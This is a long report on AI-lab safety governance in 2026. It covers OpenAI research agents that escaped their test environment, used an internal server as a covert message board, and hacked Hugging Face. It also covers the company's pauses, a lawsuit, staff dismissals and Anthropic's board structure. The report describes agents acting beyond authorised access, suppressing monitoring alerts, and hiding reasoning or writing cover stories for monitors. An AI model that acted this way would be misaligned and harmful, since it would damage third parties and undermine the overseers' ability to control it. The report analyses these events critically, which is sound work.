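OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release, but the first serious accident after the company's restructuring came mainly from a model it never intended to release. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, AI agents escaped their isolated test computers, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They ran code on its servers, stole credentials and copied four private code repositories while looking for the test's answers.

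Nobody ordered the attack, but people at OpenAI had made several decisions that allowed it. Afterwards they had to decide what to stop and for how long. The fullest account is the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, which describes most of these decisions without naming who made them.

### The warnings before the break-in

On 12 May an agent in training left a note for other agents on one of OpenAI's internal servers. More notes followed, and the server became a message board for agents that OpenAI had set to work separately. Late in May an internal team saw an agent using the board and other agents reaching the internet without permission, but training continued. OpenAI has not said which team this was, whether it told anyone senior, or whether it had the authority to stop a training run.

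A pause in May would have delayed research but no product launch, because these were research models. Continuing made the problem worse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack.

On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. They saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other machines, but advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents had taken administrator control of the server the evening before, but OpenAI seems to have discovered this only on 5 July.

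Stopping the test then for a few days to investigate would mostly have delayed some test results. A long interruption might have held up a product, because OpenAI uses ExploitGym to decide what safeguards a model needs before release.

Late on 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. Responders found an unauthorised user account and signs that someone had gained administrator control. They took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the known weakness and brought a rebuilt server online. Testing resumed on 7 July. Within about a day agents were back on the internet, and on 11 July they began extracting secrets from Hugging Face's servers.

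OpenAI has not said who approved the restart. It says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. But on-call staff had identified the board eight days before the crash investigation, so the information was lost within OpenAI's response operation.

Those leaders did know that something had taken over an internal server, but they appear to have treated this as a security hole to close rather than as evidence about what the models had learned to do. In *What Happened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticises OpenAI for repairing the server but continuing to train models that had already trained with the message board. Keeping the test offline while somebody looked for other ways out would have taken days. Discarding or retraining the models would have set OpenAI back much further,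 though it had no plan to sell the one that did most of the damage.

OpenAI had also chosen not to extend its best monitoring to this test. It already used automated monitors to read many models' chains of thought, the reasoning that models write as they work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Running that system takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

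### Disclosure and the August slowdown

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its data, still unaware that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's responders to the test, and they began stopping it about five and a half hours later. They connected the two incidents on 20 July and told Hugging Face. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

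By then OpenAI probably could not have kept its role secret for long, because Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police and found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. OpenAI still deserves some credit for disclosing within a day, before it understood what had happened, because waiting would have kept other companies from checking their own systems. But the decision is weak evidence of how OpenAI would handle an incident that outsiders could not trace.

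Executives at other AI companies pressed OpenAI for details. OpenAI replied that it was conducting a review overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings.

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the break-in. On 7 August it found that Astra, a model it did plan to sell, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. It paused internal work on Astra until it met stricter security rules (Maundrill, 2026, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*).

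OpenAI disclosed the wider slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff ran smaller experiments and gathered evidence that the models were aligned. OpenAI did not say which executive or committee had ordered the pause.

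This time the delay affected products. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. It also could not count on its closest rival, Anthropic, to wait. Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Altman had told a newsletter that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

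### The restart and the September pause

Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, two days after describing it as still on hold. OpenAI had promised to gather more evidence of alignment first, but its August announcements did not specify what result would be good enough. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the experiments had met a standard or managers had decided the company had waited long enough.

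GPT-6 Astra was on sale by 11 September, and demand was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Another month's delay might have cost OpenAI a month of those sales while rivals improved their own models.

On 20 September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, as it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk*. As far as is known, OpenAI has not credited this decision to a particular executive or to the SSC.

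OpenAI did not stop any training runs over unauthorised internet access in May, but in September it paused its most advanced work for eleven days after a similar sign. The September pause was probably easier to accept because Astra was already earning money, so the pause delayed its successors instead. OpenAI was also under much closer public scrutiny by then. Even so, the pause is the clearest evidence that people at OpenAI had changed how they responded to a warning.

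### The missing safeguards for "Critical" models

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is supposed to settle such decisions in advance. It requires safeguards for "Critical" models even during development. Writing those safeguards early helps because nobody yet has a finished model to sell or a rival's launch to beat.

The April 2025 framework specified no safeguards for the Critical level, but OpenAI had said it would add them before any model reached that level. There was a reasonable case for waiting, because engineers cannot easily design protections against abilities nobody has seen. But once Astra approached the threshold, OpenAI had to write the rules restricting the model while deciding how soon to sell it.

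On 18 August, OpenAI promised to revise the framework. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A review by Not For Private Gain that month found that OpenAI still had not added the missing safeguards to the framework. The group lists the protections OpenAI used instead, including isolated testing, restricted network access and stronger encryption, and calls them improvised.

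The framework had some effect. A preliminary finding about Astra was enough to pause much of the work on it, weeks before OpenAI was sure. But the framework did not tell managers what would justify resuming. Not For Private Gain reads it as requiring OpenAI to stop developing a model once it is judged Critical. OpenAI would presumably answer that its new safeguards met the requirement. Because OpenAI both wrote the safeguards and judged whether they were sufficient, the framework did little to restrain it at that point.

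To find out how dangerous a model is, OpenAI tests it with some safeguards switched off, which is safe only if the model cannot get out of the test environment. OpenAI had checked that environment before the Hugging Face attack, but the agents found flaws in it that nobody had known about. A review before launch would have come too late or not at all, because the research model behind most of the attack had never been a candidate for release.

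OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mostly covers released models, but in some cases it also covers internal models that get around oversight, which is close to what happened in July.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first changes concerned the power to stop work. Under a rule announced in August, staff must pause a training run or test if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve its restart, the two decisions that went wrong in June and July. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI jobs that the company introduced in November. Staff can now cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

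A faster switch would not have helped on 27 June, because the on-call staff did not think stopping was necessary. The 30-minute rule is more relevant, since it makes a pause the default when staff are unsure, but it still depends on the monitors noticing something. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reveal its real goals. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their goals.

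OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to look for ways out of the training environment. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, OpenAI describes what these models found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. Finding these weaknesses through its own tests is better than finding them through another accident, but the findings also suggest that such models are difficult to contain.

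At the end of September OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those already used in aviation and nuclear power. It has since introduced safety cases, and it reviews a model before moving it from research to staff use and again before releasing it to the public. The review before staff use fills part of the gap left by a committee whose clearest power is over releases.

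OpenAI's most expensive decision to pause may have been shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it gave up one planned product but was delayed only briefly.

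### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are.

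In the suit, California calls OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the community. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The state also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If that disclosure is accurate, some of the safeguards OpenAI relied on after July also had serious weaknesses.

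OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. He is partly right, since models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in 2026, after staff accidentally left them in environments that were not properly isolated. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's case arguably the most serious.

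Comparing OpenAI with other labs does not rebut the claim that it ignored its own warnings. OpenAI has partly conceded this claim, writing that some early signs "should have triggered an earlier response" and that the incident should never have happened. It has a stronger defence against the claim that the incident was "foreseeable", because its staff did not know about the particular flaws the agents used. California can reply that the staff did not need to know about those flaws, because they had already seen agents get round one set of restrictions and could have expected the agents to try again.

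### Did OpenAI's governance fail or work?

In May, governance seems to have failed because warnings did not reach people with the authority to act, but this only partly explains the following weeks. On 27 June the on-call staff knew about the message board and still advised against stopping. In July the leaders in charge knew that an internal server had been taken over and let testing resume within two days. Better reporting would have helped, but staff and leaders also needed a rule requiring them to stop when they did not understand what they were seeing.

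The opposite reading is that governance worked, because OpenAI stopped valuable training, spent heavily on monitoring and gave up a planned release. The company had also sometimes acted on internal warnings before the scandal. On 20 July, the day before it disclosed the attack, it reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused staff access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures its earlier tests had missed.

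On the public evidence, OpenAI's governance failed before the attack and improved after it. The later pauses were real, but they followed an accident that the whole industry was watching, and they lasted only two weeks in August and eleven days in September. A company several months ahead can pause for that long without losing its lead, and even one only slightly ahead might prefer such pauses to another scandal. They do not show that OpenAI would accept a delay long enough for a rival to overtake it.

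Internal company records could settle much of this. Messages from May would show whether the team that saw the board asked anyone to stop training, and whether a manager refused. If a manager refused because of a deadline, commercial pressure would be a better explanation than poor communication. Records of the restarts on 7 July and 28 August would show who approved them, what evidence the approvers had, and whether the Safety Advisory Group or the SSC objected. The SSC's minutes would show when its members first learned of the problem and whether they ordered any of the later pauses or only heard about them.

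Outside investigators have not yet examined the most important period. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That leaves out the sighting in May, the advice on 27 June and most of the response to the crash. California's lawsuit could produce evidence about these events if it reaches the stage where OpenAI must hand over documents and its staff must testify, much as Musk's lawsuit produced the first sworn account of the SSC's work.

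Future decisions may be easier to check. In November OpenAI began letting assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the rules for interviewing employees, resolving disputes and publishing findings. The assessors could report whether a warning from a junior employee now stops a run, and whether managers set the conditions for restarting before seeing the results. It would be especially informative to know how OpenAI responds to a danger that no outsider has noticed, when it would lose its lead by delaying for long.

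## Disputes between safety staff and management

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The New York Times reported the exchange, and *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how twenty Democratic members of Congress raised it with Sam Altman in October. The two employees had probably found a real weakness, since OpenAI says its later monitoring would have caught the attack more than a day ahead.

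That dispute was about a release date. Others have started over computing power, how to interpret ambiguous test results, what staff may tell outsiders, or whether staff can still trust the people in charge.

### The superalignment team's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out, within four years, how to align AI much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its share never came close to 20 percent and that management repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

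Both sides could argue about the promise because OpenAI did not say how it would spread the computing power over the four years. An even split would give the team 5 percent of the 2023 total each year, or only 2.5 percent of the company's current total if that total had since doubled. Management could also argue that ChatGPT's customers needed the chips and paid for the research. But the team's leaders had planned around a much larger share, and nobody outside the company could check how much the team got.

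Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power, that he had long disagreed with management about priorities, and that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier, made no such complaint in public and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI. Altman conceded that OpenAI had a lot more to do, as Leike had said.

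OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reports that within two weeks the company announced the Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as one of its leaders. A committee of directors can question a release, but it does not do the research the team had wanted the chips for.

The team had already lost two members in April, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had angered management with a memo to directors about OpenAI's weak protection against foreign theft. He had also refused to sign the staff letter of November 2023. He said the supposed leak was a harmless planning document he had sent to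 three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, thought the story looked bad for OpenAI if it was true and complete, but warned that it was only Aschenbrenner's side.

### Agreements not to criticise the company

Leike's public criticism was unusual, partly because OpenAI asked departing staff to promise in writing never to disparage the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed this in Vox in May 2024, and reported that staff could not mention the promise either. Those who refused to sign could lose their vested shares, which they had already earned by staying long enough.

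Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign a nondisparagement agreement, even though this put at risk his vested shares, which he estimated made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and his signature. He may not have read them closely. The threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out. Within days of the first article, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said it would not cancel vested shares.

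Confidentiality agreements remained, and in June eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that these agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). In the letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full, they asked for an anonymous way to reach directors, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed.

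Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signatories called OpenAI reckless without giving many details. Readers could do little with a general accusation, but signatories who gave details might have broken the agreements they were complaining about.

### The preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. The team had changed leaders several times since 2023. When OpenAI reassigned the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, in 2024, a former senior employee thought the company had sidelined the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all", according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

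In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and had described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said that the team still existed and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (statement to Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

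Despite the word "disbanded", both accounts describe senior staff who are each responsible for one kind of risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin worried that no single team saw all the risks together any more. For example, a model might fall just short of the threshold for hacking and also be somewhat better at improving AI systems. Two specialists might each pass it, while a team that saw both results might ask for more tests. Under OpenAI's description, Jain would have to notice the combination.

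The reorganisation also affects who interprets ambiguous results. A specialist in a research group with a launch deadline may interpret a borderline score more generously than someone outside the group. In OpenAI's favour, it paused much of its work on Astra about a week after the reported break-up, based on a preliminary finding.

### The October dismissals

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of the two outside groups that examined the attack. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing down the most advanced AI so that safety could catch up, according to a letter the three later published. The organisers of the July 2026 open letter that called for tools to slow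 AI development had adopted the term.

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) sets out their accounts. Korbak said OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR but did not tell him what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. Balesni said he was told on his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI told her she was dismissed for opening an executive's email. She said she had needed the access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it never did (Forlini, 2026, in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

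OpenAI said all three researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

The company reportedly suspected that the researchers had passed model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Constantin writes that the company checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research, the other group that had investigated the attack. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside. People who leak secrets use disappearing messages, but so do people who just want privacy, and neither side can show what the deleted messages contained.

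OpenAI had reason to worry about security. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) notes that the company dismissed the researchers after police arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. Yudkowsky's 2017 list would also have required OpenAI to stop its designs from leaking. But managers who enforce secrecy for good reasons also gain control over what outsiders learn about the company's safety.

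In a four-page letter published on 8 October, the three fired safety researchers addressed the Safety and Security Committee and two of OpenAI's advisory bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models, to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with others in the field. They also denied telling The Information about concerns that Astra would be hard to monitor. They warned that the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues, and feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR.

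In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader at OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The fear about METR proved wrong, since OpenAI let METR and other groups work inside the company in November. The fear about colleagues is harder to check, because researchers who decide not to write a memo leave no record of that decision.

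On the public evidence, neither side has proved its case. OpenAI's explanation is too general to test, and the researchers may not know everything the investigators found. Members of Congress asked OpenAI to specify what the three researchers had shared and why it justified dismissal. The directors on the Safety and Security Committee could demand the same information without having to publish it.

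OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

### Warnings from inside Anthropic

Most public criticism of this kind had concerned OpenAI rather than Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had researched AI training at both companies over three years, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not understood what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had, but were racing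 anyway because they believed that no rival would be as responsible.

Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

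Both sides therefore accepted that the danger was real. Coxon thought it was a reason to stop racing. The opposing view is that if the most careful company drops out, the others will carry on with one less restraint. Which view is right depends partly on whether the careful company's presence makes its rivals safer or only faster, and Coxon's experience at two of the companies does not settle that.

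Executives at both companies have also denied that safety and capability inherently conflict, arguing that more powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time. They accept that the failures can be more severe. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does ten times as much harm when it does, the expected harm is five times greater. A manager who cites the frequency of failures and a safety researcher who cites their severity can therefore draw different conclusions from the same tests.

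By November the doubts had spread at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report, drew on accounts from more than two dozen people who knew of the internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared executives would choose profit over safety.

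Mills's sources also said that some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. This makes the argument over test results much harder to settle, because a model that can do this might pass a safety test by showing testers the behavior they want to see, even if it is unsafe.

OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The sources were anonymous, and "many" could mean a small part of two large workforces. But OpenAI had already shelved one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over its alignment results, and Hubinger and Marks had said similar things under their own names.

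Staff have debated a proposal to keep the strongest models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face attack supports that, because it came mainly from a model that OpenAI never planned to release. At OpenAI, the proposal would also put the most dangerous systems outside the Safety and Security Committee's clearest power, which is to stop a release.

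### What staff can do, and what the law protects

Objecting to a manager is the least risky course for employees, who keep their jobs, colleagues and access to the models. It sometimes works, as when OpenAI postponed a model in September 2026 after its researchers raised security concerns. It failed for the two employees who complained about monitoring, and for Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind after months of objecting to its Pentagon contract. In both of the failed cases, management would have had to give up something it badly wanted.

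Employees can also take safety concerns to someone other than their manager. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, a boss, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk roughly as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

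Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and pass reports on to directors at least every quarter. If a dismissed employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An older California law covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities or to a superior.

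Neither law covers a conversation with an outside safety group. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, made this point about the October dismissals and added that the law probably should not protect such disclosures (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). His view is easy to defend when the information would help a rival or a foreign government, but less convincing when the disclosure describes a safety failure without revealing technical secrets. Korbak's position is also unusual because talking to METR was part of his job.

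The three might have a better claim if they had also reported a catastrophic danger internally at OpenAI and could show that this contributed to their dismissal. It is not publicly known whether they did. SB 53 protects an employee who complains about poor monitoring, but even a successful claim would compensate the employee without obliging the company to act on the warning, and managers could still release the model.

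Federal securities rules offer employees a narrower route for raising concerns. A company may not prevent anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and in July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the commission that OpenAI's agreements had done so. Because the commission's job is to protect investors, this route suits an employee who thinks the company has misled investors about a danger. It does little for an employee who thinks the company has described the danger accurately and is going ahead despite it.

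Resigning costs more, because AI companies pay much of their staff's wages in shares that vest over several years, commonly four. A researcher who receives $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, and leaves after one, gives up $3 million, or $9 million if the price has tripled. Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, because staff usually have to wait for a sale that the company arranges. In 2024 former OpenAI employees worried that the company would exclude them from these sales. A stock market listing makes vested shares easier to sell, usually after a waiting period, but staff who leave still lose their unvested shares.

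The shares also give people who stay a reason to prefer a quick release, since a long delay could lower their price. But they make a resignation more believable. Kokotajlo was ready to lose most of his family's wealth so that he could speak, which is better evidence of sincerity than a memo.

If their employer tolerates it, staff can speak publicly without resigning, as Hubinger and Marks did. They can also act together, which makes it harder to single anyone out. The 2024 letter had 13 signatories, and the July 2026 letter had more than a thousand. Neither put as much pressure on a company as the November 2023 letter, in which nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless Altman returned. No comparable group is known to have threatened to leave over a safety decision.

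### Do departures make a company less safe?

Kokotajlo estimated in Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's staff working on the long-term safety of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August 2024. He described people giving up one by one, and a chilling effect on those who wanted to publish research on the risks. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left that October and gave limits on publishing as one reason. Each departure may leave the remaining sceptics with fewer allies, and management may replace those who leave with people who are easier to work with.

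This probably did weaken OpenAI, but it does not explain the company's worst failure very well. In 2026 OpenAI still employed people who noticed the lack of monitoring and told executives about it, but they lacked the authority to make the executives delay the tests. Another ten researchers with the same concerns might have made the warning harder to dismiss, but they could not have stopped the tests either.

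Employees who leave take their knowledge with them. Jan Leike and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's co-founders, both left OpenAI for Anthropic. Such moves may be good for safety across the industry, but they also strengthen a competitor and so add to the pressure on the company they left.

Departures inform the public. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. It is less certain that departures change the company's behavior. OpenAI dropped its exit agreements within days of the first press report, because the terms were indefensible and easy to change. The problem Leike complained about would have been expensive to fix, and OpenAI dissolved his team instead. OpenAI's costly pauses in 2026 followed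 an accident and a later security scare, and the company did not attribute them to anyone's resignation.

An employee who cares about safety therefore has the most reason to leave when they have specific information that the public lacks and the company could not easily discount. Without it, they may do more good by staying, especially if they can speak openly from inside. Hubinger kept his job and continued to speak publicly after agreeing with Coxon. Safety staff at OpenAI might now hesitate to speak openly while employed there, even if the October dismissals were entirely about the handling of information.

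## Anthropic's trust, founder share and stock market listing

Hubinger and Marks could say publicly that Anthropic, their employer, was in a dangerous race, but neither could stop it from training a model. Its board of directors can, and the holders of two unusual shares determine who sits on the board. A trust with no financial stake in the company holds one share, and the seven founders hold the other, which Anthropic issued when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026.

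### Why the founders left OpenAI

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Amodei later told Fortune that the group had believed especially strongly that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that computing power alone would not give them good values. He has denied that they left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He has said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to pursue your own with people you trust.

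Anthropic's founders wanted to train frontier models, work out how to make them safe, and show that a careful company could succeed commercially. Rivals would then have a reason to copy its precautions, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". But Anthropic is itself another strong competitor, so the plan reduces the danger only if rivals copy enough of its precautions to offset the added competition.

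Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic sold shares to investors from the start, so it needed a way to stop them from taking control of its safety decisions.

### How the trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), but its founders did not think that was enough. Anthropic explained that PBC status does not make directors accountable to the public, so in 2023 it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees elect some of the company's directors.

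The trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove certain directors but carries no right to profits and no vote on general company business. At first the trust could elect only one director. That number rose as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, and since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who worked on the design, explains that the trust must also receive notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. This notice gives the trustees time to object but no veto.

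The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. They serve one-year terms and can be reappointed indefinitely. Investors and other outsiders have no say in who serves, and a trustee who displeases the others could lose their seat within a year.

The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the listing. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in mid-2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. By then, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge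 whom Anthropic had welcomed in January for his knowledge of law and international affairs, was no longer listed as a trustee. Anthropic says trustees own none of its shares and receive none of its profits.

### Who elects the board

Anthropic now has five classes of stock, described in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed with the US securities regulator before the listing.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Share of profits |
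|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

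In the general vote, shareholders elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose and decide most other questions put to them. The founders' single Class F share always carries 50.1 percent of this vote, however much stock Anthropic sells, so the founders would win even if every Class A shareholder voted against them. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic warned buyers they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

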